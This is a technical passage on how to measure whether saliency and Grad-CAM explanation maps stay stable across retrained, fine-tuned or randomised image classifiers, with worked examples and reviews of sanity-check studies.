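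$$\left(\frac{k_1+2\,\bar a\,\bar b}{k_1+\bar a^2+\bar b^2}\right)\left(\frac{k_2+2\,s_{ab}}{k_2+s_a^2+s_b^2}\right).$$

Here the means, the standard deviations $s_a$ and $s_b$, and the covariance $s_{ab}$ are computed only over the window. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ keep the fractions stable when the other terms are close to zero. For maps scaled from 0 to 1, common values are $k_1=0.0001$ and $k_2=0.0009$.

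Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of cells above a threshold in both maps, divided by the number above it in at least one. The last measure is the distance between the maps' centres, where a centre is the average position weighted by brightness.

Take the maps $A=(0.9,0.6,0.3,0)$ and $B=(0.6,0.9,0,0.3)$, each a row of four cells.

| Measure | Result | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.6 | 0.27 / 0.45 |
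| Spearman | 0.6 | Every rank differs by one |
| SSIM, one window | 0.60 | Equal means and variances, so nearly the same as Pearson |
| IoU at threshold 0.2 | 0.5 | Cells 1, 2, 3 against cells 1, 2, 4 |
| IoU at threshold 0.5 | 1 | Cells 1, 2 in both |
| IoU at threshold 0.7 | 0 | Cell 1 against cell 2 |
| Shift of the centre | 0.33 cells | From 1.67 to 2.00 |

These maps agree perfectly at a threshold of 0.5 and not at all at 0.7, so a tester could make them look stable or unstable by choosing the threshold. To prevent this, the tester should choose the measures and thresholds before seeing the results, or plot IoU over the whole range of thresholds.

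The five measures above need only two maps, but others, such as a signal-to-noise ratio and a classifier-based consistency score, need a collection of models.

### What each measure ignores

Spearman correlation compares only the brightness ranks of pixels, so the order of thousands of nearly black pixels can outweigh the few bright ones. Pearson correlation uses the brightness values themselves, so a few bright pixels can hide changes among the dim ones. For example, the maps (1, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01) and (1, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03) share one bright cell but order the dim cells in reverse. Their Pearson correlation is 0.999 and their Spearman correlation is 0.2. Pearson correlation describes their similarity better if only the bright spot matters to the reader.

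The same disagreement occurs in real comparisons. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) compares maps from before and after randomising a model's weights, and Pearson correlation gives them a higher similarity than rank correlation does.

Many papers use cosine similarity, which is Pearson correlation without subtracting the means. For maps with no negative values, it can be high even when the maps peak in different places. The maps (0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9) have a Pearson correlation of −1 but a cosine similarity of 0.993. *qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) reports a similar result for the built-in patch maps of a small medical image classifier. After full randomisation of the weights, the maps still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the originals, but their rank correlation was negative, and the overlap between the brightest 10% of patches was 0.109, where chance gives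 0.10.

IoU ignores differences in value within the highlighted region and outside it. With a fixed threshold, the regions also differ in size if one map is brighter overall. Keeping the brightest 10% of cells in each map avoids this, but then both maps highlight 10% even when one of them is nearly flat. Papers also divide the shared area by different quantities. If two maps share half of their top cells, the overlap Angelakis reports would be 0.5, but IoU would be 0.33.

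The centre of a map doesn't describe its shape. The maps (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) have the same centre but no highlighted cell in common. For an X-ray with a patch in each lung, the centre may lie between the lungs, where neither map highlights anything. The measure works best for maps with a single bright spot.

### Signs, scaling and the coarse grid

Taking absolute values can hide a complete reversal. If the gradients at four pixels are (4, −3, 2, −1) in one model and (−4, 3, −2, 1) in the other, each pixel has opposite effects on the score in the two models. The signed maps have a correlation of −1, but the absolute maps are identical. The saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues drops the signs, so a tester who uses it should also save the signed gradients and compare them separately.

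Rescaling a map by a positive factor or adding a constant to it changes neither correlation, but either can change SSIM a great deal. Suppose two patches contain unrelated noise with equal means and a standard deviation of 0.1. Their covariance is zero, so their SSIM is 0.0009/0.0209, or 0.04. If each map also has one extreme pixel elsewhere, dividing each map by its maximum might shrink the noise to a standard deviation of 0.01. The SSIM of the same two patches would then be 0.0009/0.0011, or 0.82, even though the noise is still unrelated.

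*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) divides each map by the square root of its mean squared value, following Binder and colleagues. This quantity depends on all the pixels and varies less than the maximum does. Dividing by it doesn't confine the map to a fixed range, so the method suits comparisons better than display, and the tester has to set the SSIM constants to match the maps' range.

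Grad-CAM's final ReLU sets negative cells to zero, and shared zeros count as agreement. The map from the earlier two-channel example was (2, −0.5, 0.5, −1) before the ReLU. A second map of (2, −1, 0.5, −0.5) has a Spearman correlation of 0.8 with it. After the ReLU, both maps are (2, 0, 0.5, 0), and the correlation is 1. Comparing the maps before the ReLU reveals changes that the heatmap doesn't show, so it makes sense to report the correlation both before and after. If one map is blank, the correlation is undefined because its formula divides by zero. The tester needs a rule for such pairs and should report how many there are.

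Software then stretches the 7 by 7 grid to 224 by 224 pixels, which turns 49 numbers into 50,176 without adding information. Any significance test that counts the pixels as separate observations will greatly overstate the evidence. If two maps had 49 unrelated values each, their correlation would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.14, so a correlation of 0.25 for a single image would be unremarkable. With 50,176 unrelated values, the standard deviation would be 0.004. It is better to compare Grad-CAM maps on their original grid. On that grid, the brightest 10% is about five cells. Swapping one of them lowers the overlap by 0.2, so small differences in overlap mean little for individual images.

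### Reference scores

Suppose the fine-tuned X-ray classifier's maps have an average Spearman correlation of 0.6 with those from before fine-tuning. We can't tell from this number alone whether the maps are similar. We also need reference scores, which come from comparisons whose right answer is known, such as running the same model twice or comparing two unrelated models. If the same model run twice scores 1, then 0.6 is poor if unrelated models score 0.55, but quite good if they score 0.05.

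| Comparison | What the score contains |
|---|---|
| Same model, same image, run twice | The ceiling, which falls below 1 if the method or software is random |
| Same model, two different images | Agreement that doesn't depend on the image, such as a preference for the centre |
| Trained model and randomised copy, same image | The floor, which contains agreement that doesn't depend on training |

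For saliency maps and Grad-CAM, the ceiling should be 1. Comparing different images takes no extra computation, because the tester can pair each image's map with the next image's map from the same model. In many datasets the object is in the middle of the image, so maps of unrelated images overlap there.

The randomised copy has the same architecture and receives the same image, and both can leave traces in its map. Edges in a photograph often show up in gradients even when the model is untrained. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) show that a convolution that moves its window two pixels at a time can put a checkerboard pattern into the gradient, because different pixels are multiplied by different weights. Two models with the same architecture may share such a pattern even if they have learned nothing in common.

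Random noise is a poor substitute for these references. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with masks of random numbers, and the average score was within 0.002 of zero on all four measures. This confirms that the measures don't give high scores to everything. But noise has no edges, centre or smooth regions, so maps from unrelated models could score higher.

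One can express a score $s$ as a fraction of the distance from the floor $f$ to the ceiling $c$:

$$\frac{s-f}{c-f}.$$

In an invented example, saliency maps score 0.50 with a floor of 0.05, and Grad-CAM scores 0.75 with a floor of 0.60. The ceiling is 1 for both. Grad-CAM has the higher raw score, but it covers only 38% of the distance from floor to ceiling, while saliency maps cover 47%. These fractions are unreliable if the floors are inaccurate and erratic if a floor is close to the ceiling, so the raw scores, floors and ceiling should appear beside them.

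### Why raw scores favour Grad-CAM

Smooth, coarse maps such as Grad-CAM's tend to correlate more, because a small shift leaves most of a smooth blob in place. For example, the row (0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0) has a correlation of 0.66 with itself shifted by one cell. For a row that alternates between 0 and 1, the same shift gives a correlation of −1.

Averaging has an even stronger effect. Suppose two saliency maps contain the same underlying pattern plus unrelated noise, and the noise has nine times the variance of the pattern. Their correlation is 1/(1+9), or 0.1. Averaging each map over blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, the size of a Grad-CAM cell, reduces the noise variance by a factor of 1,024. If the pattern is constant within each block, the correlation rises to 0.99, although neither model has changed.

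Experiments with randomised weights support this. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reports that coarse maps stay structurally more similar after randomisation, and identifies Grad-CAM's resolution as a problem in such tests. So similarity scores of 0.8 for Grad-CAM and 0.3 for saliency maps don't show that Grad-CAM is more stable.

A tester can judge each method against its own reference scores and average the saliency maps down to 7 by 7 before comparing them. If Grad-CAM's advantage disappears at equal resolution, it came from Grad-CAM's coarser grid. A possible theoretical explanation for any remaining advantage is that Grad-CAM with a simple classifier head avoids the jumps in ReLU slopes.

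### The randomisation test

The floor comes from a weight-randomisation test that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018 to find attribution methods whose maps hardly depend on the model. Randomising the weights destroys what the model has learned, so the maps should change. This makes the test the opposite control to an exact rewrite.

The main version of the test, cascading randomisation, starts with a trained network and replaces the weights of its top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers. It then recomputes the maps and compares them with the originals. Next it randomises the layer below as well, and continues down until no trained weights are left. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 steps, each of which also reset the biases and batch normalisation values. The test was also run on smaller networks for handwritten digits and clothing. A second version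 randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others trained.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared maps using Spearman correlation, once keeping the signs of the values and once using absolute values. For the ImageNet maps, it also used the structural similarity index (SSIM) and compared histograms of oriented gradients, which summarise the directions of the edges in each part of a picture.

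Unlike gradient and Grad-CAM maps, Guided Backpropagation maps barely changed. This method sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU on the backward pass, which gives pictures with crisp outlines. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those pictures by the Grad-CAM heatmap, also failed the test. In one example, a network estimated children's ages from hand X-rays, and its Guided Backpropagation maps were virtually indistinguishable with trained and random weights.

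The result for integrated gradients depended on the measure. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several randomization steps, and the correlation of absolute values stayed high. When signs were kept, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as passing, but its result also looks less clear on Inception v3, where its SSIM scores clustered with those of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM at the top of the range. Grad-CAM's maps are smooth and coarse, which would explain a high SSIM even if the highlighted region had moved.

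In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Gradient maps again changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the digits.

*When Explanations Lie* (2019) investigates why maps from such modified forms of backpropagation change so little. The experiment starts the backward pass from two random vectors and measures how similar the results become in lower layers. If the results always point in the same direction, the lower layers have erased the information from the top layers, and randomising the top layers can't affect the shape of the map.

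### Criticism and repairs

Later work agreed that a map should depend on the model, but found several faults in the measurement. One is that some of the similarity between maps comes from the image. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) found that methods that multiply by the input carry the image's structure into the map whatever the weights are, which helps explain why the bird is visible.

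The task also affects how much the maps differ. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so the maps for a trained and a random network may both highlight it, and the trained network's map would be correct. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built tasks that ruled this out. In one, they joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group of classes. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed in 2018, passed this test because it highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both halves for a random one. They showed only example maps for this task, but one clear change is enough to refute the claim that the method ignores the model.

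Binder and colleagues identified two deeper problems. The first is that noise gets the best possible result, because the test counts low similarity as a good result and unrelated noise has zero covariance and therefore a very low SSIM. Gradients of deep ReLU networks score well partly because they resemble noise. But when Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each method ranked highest and measured how far the class score fell, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients on the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set.

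The second problem is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network intact. Lower layers still respond strongly to a face and weakly to a lawn, and random weights above them tend to preserve that difference. By a theorem in the paper, if one of two equally large groups of activations is at least ten times as strong as the other, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a randomly weighted sum. Shortcuts have a similar effect. Randomising one late convolution in a ResNet-34 left the logits strongly correlated with the originals, because the shortcut carried activations past it. A faithful map should therefore stay partly the same.

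Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation changes a method's maps, but can't rank the methods that pass.

Hedström and colleagues tried three repairs on VGG-16 and ResNet-18:

- They randomised from the bottom up. Accuracy fell to chance after the first step in either direction, but map similarity fell faster from the bottom, and Guided Backpropagation proved much more sensitive to the weights than it had seemed.
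- They averaged each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, which removes some of the advantage of noisy methods. The largest SSIM gap between methods narrowed only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.
- They dropped the comparison of maps and measured how much more complex a map becomes after full randomisation.

For the complexity measure, they sort a map's values into 100 bins and compute the entropy, $\xi=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of values in bin $i$. The score is the relative rise from the original map $e$ to the randomised map $\hat e$:

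$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

A map with its values split evenly between two bins has an entropy of 0.69. If the values spread evenly over four bins after randomisation, the entropy rises to 1.39 and the score is 1. A method that returns pure noise no longer gets a high score. It should score about zero, because its maps are equally complex before and after randomisation. However, the score is also zero when a bright spot moves across the image without changing its values, so the measure misses changes in position.

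The repairs changed the rankings considerably, and the complexity measure ranked Guided Backpropagation above plain gradients. Every method's maps changed to some degree, so all the methods passed the yes-or-no version. Hedström and colleagues also rated the tests' reliability from 0 to 1. The repaired versions usually scored higher than the original, but none scored above 0.74.

Researchers still use the test but claim less for it. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies it as a complementary diagnostic and acknowledges Binder and colleagues' criticism. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports Spearman scores for the first randomised layer of 0.09 when randomising from the top down, 0.30 from the bottom up and 0.11 when randomising layers separately. All three are low enough to pass, but they would be an unreliable basis for ranking. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*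 treats passing as necessary but not sufficient, since a map can depend on the model and still be useless.

### Why one test is not enough

Testing near pairs also requires the randomisation test, because a method can produce stable maps by ignoring the model. An edge detector, for example, outlines the objects in an image without using any model. For two equivalent networks $F$ and $G$, its maps satisfy $\phi(F,x)=\phi(G,x)$, so it meets implementation invariance. It also meets the approximate version with $C=0$, because its map stays the same when the model changes. It scores a perfect 1 on every near pair, but it also scores 1 when one of the models has random weights, so it fails the randomisation test.

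It is just as easy to build a method that fails in the opposite way, such as one that seeds a random number generator with the network's weights and returns the noise. Its map changes whenever the weights do, so it gets the best possible score on the randomisation test, but it fails on exact rewrites, which change the weights without changing the network's outputs.

| Method | Maps for an exact rewrite | Maps after full randomisation |
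|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | Same (pass) | Same (fail) |
| Noise seeded by the weights | Different (fail) | Different (pass) |
| Input gradients | Same (pass) | Different (pass) |
| Grad-CAM | Same for reordering and rescaling, can differ for others | Different (pass) |

### Uncertainty over images and draws

An average similarity of 0.9 can mean that every image scores 0.9, or that 90% of images score 1 and the rest score 0. A doctor who looks at one map at a time would care about the difference. The median, the 5th percentile and the share of images that score below the floor distinguish these cases.

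The average also needs an error margin, and the hospital's 5,000 comparisons per noise level share 500 images and ten noisy networks. If images differ from one another with a standard deviation of $\sigma_I$, networks with $\sigma_D$, and the remaining variation is $\sigma_E$, the standard error of the average over $N$ images and $R$ networks is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_I^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_D^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{NR}}.$$

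With $\sigma_I=0.15$, $\sigma_D=0.02$ and $\sigma_E=0.10$, this gives a standard error of 0.009. Treating all 5,000 comparisons as independent would give 0.003. Adding more images wouldn't help much, because the error of 0.006 from having only ten networks would remain.

If the variances are unknown, the tester can estimate a confidence interval by resampling. In each round, the tester picks 500 images and ten networks at random, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the average. The middle 95% of a few thousand such averages is an approximate 95% confidence interval, although it will be somewhat too narrow with only ten networks.

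To compare two methods, the tester should run both on the same images and networks and analyse the differences, since some images are hard for both. Angelakis averages over the images within each trained model and compares the 70 resulting pairs, correcting for testing ten measures at once. Without this correction, ten independent measures have a 40% chance of producing at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level even if the methods do not differ.

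A tester may also want to know which parts of a map are stable across draws. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, run a randomised attribution method 50 times on the same input and collect each feature's scores. They then find how far down the ranking the features' score distributions remain clearly separate. The same approach could work for noisy networks, with the cells of a Grad-CAM map as the features. If the scores of the top two cells hardly overlap across the networks but the third and fourth cells often swap ranks, the tester can rely on the order of the first two and should treat the others as tied.

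## What comparisons of retrained models found

The theory for small weight changes doesn't cover networks retrained from a new seed, so only experiments can show how similar their maps are.

*Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, 2023) reports the most detailed experiment, which trained sets of 30 networks. The networks in a set shared an architecture and training data, but had different starting weights and saw the data in different orders. The main test used ResNet18 and Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes, at 128 by 128 pixels. Accuracy on held-out images ranged only from 87.4% to 89.1%.

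### The signal-to-noise ratio

For each image, Woerl and colleagues average the 30 maps pixel by pixel to get a mean map $\mu$. They also compute the standard deviation at each pixel, $\sigma$. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the overall sizes of the two:

$$r=\frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i\mu_i^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}}.$$

Suppose two networks give the maps (3, 1) and (1, 1) for an image with two pixels. The mean map is (2, 1) and the standard deviations are 1 and 0, so $r=\sqrt5$, or 2.24. If the second map were (−3, 1), the mean map would be (0, 1), the standard deviations would be 3 and 0, and $r$ would be 0.33. When $r$ is below 1, the variation between the networks' maps is larger than their mean map.

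A ratio is hard to picture, but it converts roughly into the cosine similarity of two maps. Treat each network's map as the mean map plus a deviation of its own. If the deviations of two networks are unrelated, the expected dot product of their maps is $\|\mu\|^2$, and each map has an expected squared length of $\|\mu\|^2+\|\sigma\|^2$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\text{cosine similarity}\approx\frac{r^2}{1+r^2}.$$

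The last column below is an estimate calculated with this formula. It does not come from the paper, whose ratios are averages over many images.

| Method, on Imagenette | VGG19 | ResNet101 | ResNet18 | Estimated cosine similarity, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 1.370 | 3.171 | 2.363 | 0.85 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.748 | 1.253 | 1.171 | 0.58 |
| LIME | 0.919 | 0.982 | 0.997 | 0.50 |
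| Integrated gradients | 0.725 | 0.577 | 0.695 | 0.33 |
| SmoothGrad, applied to integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.470 | 0.681 | 0.32 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.978 | 0.587 | 0.650 | 0.30 |
| Input gradients | 0.585 | 0.444 | 0.589 | 0.26 |
| SHAP | 0.418 | 0.327 | 0.386 | 0.13 |

Input gradients on ResNet18 contained about 1.7 times as much noise as signal. Only Grad-CAM contained more signal than noise. Top-layer Grad-CAM ranked first and SHAP last for all three architectures, and the same was true on CIFAR-10.

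Grad-CAM's lead is probably smaller than it looks, though. Input gradients can be positive or negative, so unrelated gradient maps nearly cancel when averaged. With 30 networks, their ratio would be about $1/\sqrt{30}$, or 0.18. Standard Grad-CAM maps have no negative values, so they can't cancel. If every cell held a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mean would be 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.29, so even unrelated maps would have a ratio of 1.73. That ratio would be lower if the maps were mostly black. Grad-CAM's maps are also very coarse here, because a standard ResNet18 reduces a 128 by 128 image to a 4 by 4 grid.

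Averaging the gradient maps over small blocks would not remove all the differences between them. For a picture of a golf ball, one network's gradients highlighted an area that barely overlapped with the mean map. Top-layer Grad-CAM varied less, but two networks' heatmaps for a photograph of a springer spaniel still differed enough to suggest different interpretations. Woerl and colleagues hand-picked these examples to show large differences, so we can't tell from them how common such cases are.

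### How the ranking compares with the theory

The theory for near pairs predicted that Grad-CAM with a simple head would vary least, input gradients most, and integrated gradients in between. On ResNet18, the three methods followed that order for retrained networks too. Grad-CAM's ratio also halved at the intermediate layer. From ResNet18 to ResNet101, the ratio fell for input gradients but rose for top-layer Grad-CAM. That makes sense if the extra layers add ReLUs below the last feature maps but none above them. On CIFAR-10, however, the deeper network had a lower ratio for top-layer Grad-CAM too (1.373 against 1.593).

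This explanation fits VGG19 less well. Its deeper head should weaken Grad-CAM, and its Grad-CAM ratio of 1.370 is lower than ResNet18's. But Woerl and colleagues had replaced VGG19's ReLUs with softplus for Imagenette, so gradient jumps at the ReLUs' sharp bends can't explain the drop. Softplus also didn't bring VGG19's ratio for input gradients above ResNet18's. Limited curvature guarantees similar gradients only if two models have nearly equal outputs, and retrained models often don't.

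SHAP came last even though exact Shapley values meet the approximate requirement with $C=2$, but that bound is of little use here. If two networks give a class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the gap is 0.8, so a Shapley value can change by up to 1.6 within the bound, and its possible values only range from −1 to 1.

Even a tiny difference between two models' outputs can matter when the features are single pixels. If SHAP divides an output change of 1 evenly among the 16,384 pixels of a 128 by 128 image, each pixel gets about 0.00006. If the two models' outputs never differ by more than 0.001, the bound allows each score to move by 0.002, more than 30 times its size. The guarantee limits the absolute change in a score, whereas the signal-to-noise ratio measures change relative to the size of the map.

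Software also has to approximate Shapley values, because there are too many possible selections of pixels to evaluate them all. Sampling adds noise, and some programs called SHAP use gradients, so the bound doesn't apply to them. Woerl and colleagues suggest a more favorable explanation, that a method that picks out exactly the features a model uses will also show more of how that model differs from others. If so, a faithful method could still have a low ratio across retrained models.

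### Width, depth and nonlinearity

To find out what makes gradients noisy, Woerl and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, with one to four convolutional layers and 4 to 128 channels. They trained 20 networks for each combination. The signal-to-noise ratio rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the width, as expected if the extra paths through the network average out some of the noise. By that rule, four times as many channels would raise a ratio of 0.5 to 1, and the estimated cosine similarity from 0.2 to 0.5.

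Depth lowered the ratio, but nonlinearity lowered it much more, whether from ReLUs or from max-pooling, which keeps the largest value among neighbouring positions. Networks with a single layer and no nonlinearity were among the steadiest. Their training problem is convex, so it has no separate minima for different runs to reach. Even these networks showed a little noise, which Woerl and colleagues attribute to training that stopped short of the best solution.

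A year later, Wang, Siskind and Wang found the same effect of width on a larger scale (*Great Minds Think Alike*, 2024). For both plain convolutional networks and ResNets, they trained 100 networks at each of five widths and measured the cosine similarity of their input gradients. The similarity rose with width on CIFAR-10 and two harder datasets. It was close to zero before training, so the agreement comes from what the networks learn.

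One of their results sounds paradoxical. A narrow network's gradients resembled those of a wide network more than those of another narrow network, even though the two narrow ones differed only in their seeds. To explain this, scale every gradient map to length 1 and average the maps of all networks of a given width. The more the networks disagree, the shorter the average. Wang and colleagues found that the averages for different widths point in almost the same direction, so the expected similarity of two networks is roughly the product of the two lengths:

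$$\rho(k_1,k_2)\approx\sqrt{\rho(k_1,k_1)\,\rho(k_2,k_2)},$$

where $\rho(k_1,k_2)$ is the average similarity between networks of widths $k_1$ and $k_2$. If the average has length 0.2 for narrow networks and 0.4 for wide ones, two narrow networks have a similarity of 0.04, a narrow and a wide one 0.08, and two wide ones 0.16.

The same reasoning supports converting ratios to cosines. For maps of length 1, $\|\mu\|^2$ equals $\rho$ and $\|\sigma\|^2$ equals $1-\rho$, so $r^2/(1+r^2)$ is exactly $\rho$.

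### Starting weights or the order of the data

In a separate set of ResNet18 networks, Woerl and colleagues measured a ratio of 0.694 for input gradients when both the starting weights and the data order varied, and 0.830 when all the networks started with the same weights. By the conversion above, the cosine similarity rises from about 0.33 to 0.41. So about 33% of a gradient map's squared length is common to all the networks, another 8% is common to those with the same starting weights, and the remaining 59% depends on data order and other randomness in training. These rough shares suggest that fixing the starting weights removes only a small part of the variation.

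Wang and colleagues found much lower similarities but the same pattern. In one group of networks, the average similarity was 0.075 with different starting weights and between 0.085 and 0.088 with the same starting weights. Sharing only the data order made almost no difference (0.076). This matches what Bhojanapalli and colleagues had found for predictions.

The training procedure also affects how well the explanations agree. When Woerl and colleagues repeated their main test with a slower, more conventional procedure, the signal-to-noise ratio for input gradients was 0.79 instead of 0.589. They call the results similar because the noise still exceeds the signal, but the estimated cosine similarity rises from 0.26 to 0.38, a larger change than fixing the starting weights produced. Two studies may therefore report different levels of agreement because they trained their networks differently.

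In September 2026, Apicella and colleagues measured how much the highest-scoring features overlap between networks in the same pool. In small fully connected networks on tabular data, varying the starting weights generally gave less overlap than varying the data order or dropout. This difference was weaker for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. Gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and LRP showed similar trends. The tabular and image tests used different architectures, so it is unclear from this experiment whether images or convolutions reduce the influence of the starting weights.

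When a network has very little training data, its gradients can mostly reflect its starting weights, because the data does little to constrain what it learns. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) describes networks that detect heat stress in corals from molecular measurements, with only thirteen samples available. Their developers used gradients to select the most important measurements. When only the seed changed, the selections overlapped no more than random ones would, with a stability index of 0.00 to 0.06 on a scale where 1 means identical. When the seed stayed the same but the training samples changed, the index was higher, at 0.13 to 0.30.

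### Identifying a model from its maps

Another approach is to train a classifier to guess which of two models produced a map. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, in *Agree to Disagree* (2022), did this with logistic regression on the pixel scores. If $M_{ab}$ is its accuracy for models $a$ and $b$, the consistency over $\alpha$ pairs of models is

$$C=1-\frac1\alpha\sum_{(a,b)}2\,\big|M_{ab}-0.5\big|.$$

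The models in each pair had the same architecture but differed in random seed, data order or dropout rate. An accuracy of 50%, the level expected from guessing, gives a consistency of 1, and perfect accuracy gives a consistency of 0.

| Model and data | Method | Consistency | Average accuracy this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, handwritten digits | SHAP | 0.94 | 53% |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | SHAP | 0.07 | 97% |
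| DenseNet-121, chest X-rays | SHAP | 0.33 | 83% |
| DenseNet-121, chest X-rays | Integrated gradients | 0.17 | 92% |

A support vector machine separates classes by the widest possible margin. Its training problem is convex, so retraining gives nearly the same function. On the same digits, SHAP scored 0.94 with the support vector machine and 0.07 with the neural networks, which suggests that the low score comes from the networks and not from SHAP alone. Watson and colleagues conclude that retrained deep networks learn different features. They didn't test a support vector machine on the X-rays, so the 0.94 for digits and the 0.33 for X-rays come from different models as well as different tasks.

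Consistency can be near 0 even when the maps look the same. Suppose the second model's map is always the first model's map plus 0.01 at every pixel. The two maps for any image then have a Pearson correlation of exactly 1, and nobody could see the difference. But a digit image has 784 pixels, so a classifier that adds them up finds a total difference of 7.84. If pixel scores vary independently from image to image with a standard deviation of 0.05, the total has a standard deviation of only 1.4. The classifier would identify the right model 99.7% of the time, and the consistency would be 0.005. Real pixels aren't independent, so the effect would be weaker, but many small, regular differences can still add up.

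A high consistency can also be misleading. If two models give unrelated maps for each image but every pixel has the same average score and the same spread in both, logistic regression can't tell the models' maps apart. Its accuracy stays near 50% and the consistency near 1. The classifier processes each map separately, so it doesn't compare the two maps of the same image, which is the comparison a doctor would care about after a model update.

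In the X-ray study, Watson and colleagues overlaid the difference between two networks' SHAP maps on three randomly chosen X-rays. The maps differed visibly in the lungs and heart, which matter for the diagnosis, and in the background, which shouldn't matter.

### Medical images and the choice of reference

The earlier medical studies show how much the conclusion depends on the reference score. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) used two sets of chest X-rays, one for pneumonia and one for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). For each set, they trained two InceptionV3 networks and one DenseNet121. They used SSIM to compare maps within an architecture (repeatability) and between architectures (reproducibility). All the networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, so the two InceptionV3 networks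 had more in common than two trained from scratch would have.

A method passed if its average SSIM exceeded 0.5. Plain gradients failed both tests on both datasets. Grad-CAM failed both on the pneumothorax images and passed both on the pneumonia images. But 0.5 is just the midpoint of the scale from 0 to 1. A better reference is the average SSIM between one network's maps for different patients, which Arun and colleagues used only for their weight-randomisation test. The table compares it with the repeatability scores of SmoothGrad and XRAI, which sums integrated gradients over regions of the image.

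| Method and dataset | Two networks, same X-ray | One network, different X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, pneumothorax | 0.176 | 0.314 |
| SmoothGrad, pneumonia | 0.270 | 0.315 |
| XRAI, pneumothorax | 0.643 | 0.631 |
| XRAI, pneumonia | 0.836 | 0.646 |

XRAI passed the 0.5 test on the pneumothorax images, but its maps of the same X-ray from two networks were barely more similar than one network's maps of different patients, and SmoothGrad's were less similar. For Grad-CAM on the pneumonia images, maps of different patients had a similarity of 0.542, so a score of 0.52 would have passed the test despite being lower.

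The measure of similarity also affects how the methods rank. In this study, XRAI had the highest SSIM across architectures. Grad-CAM had the highest Spearman correlation across architectures in the same group's shorter paper, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), which also included XRAI and used the same pneumonia images.

In 2019, Young and colleagues compared the maps of three of their skin cancer models with equal AUC. SSIM varied by an average of 20% between the models, for both Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP. When they randomised the first of several layers in one model, SSIM fell by 23% for Grad-CAM and by 17% for Kernel SHAP. The maps therefore differed about as much between the three models as between a trained model and a copy with one layer randomised. The three models came from a search that varied the training images and settings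 as well as the randomness, so the seed isn't the only possible cause.

When one of these models confidently called a melanoma a harmless mole, its map highlighted the dark corners of the photograph, which have nothing to do with the skin. The difference between the two models' maps was informative here, and a method that gave both models the same map would have hidden it.

### Newer tests, from frozen features to vision transformers

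In April 2026, Re Depaolini and Hasson isolated the effect of the channel weights on Grad-CAM in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*. They froze the convolutional layers of six pretrained networks and trained ten new heads on each to predict how authentic people find AI-generated images. The heads had different random starts and used different splits of the data.

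| Network | Correlation of Grad-CAM maps | IoU of the top 5% of pixels | Correlation of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| VGG19 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| ResNet152 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.90 |

The new heads contained ReLUs, which can make Grad-CAM maps change abruptly, but the maps barely changed in four of the six networks. Keeping the feature maps fixed evidently makes the heatmap much more stable, though not in every network. DenseNet161's heads agreed more closely in their predictions than VGG16's did, but produced maps that agreed much less. Similar outputs therefore don't reliably indicate similar maps, even when the networks share all their convolutional layers. Grad-CAM maps from different architectures agreed only weakly to moderately.

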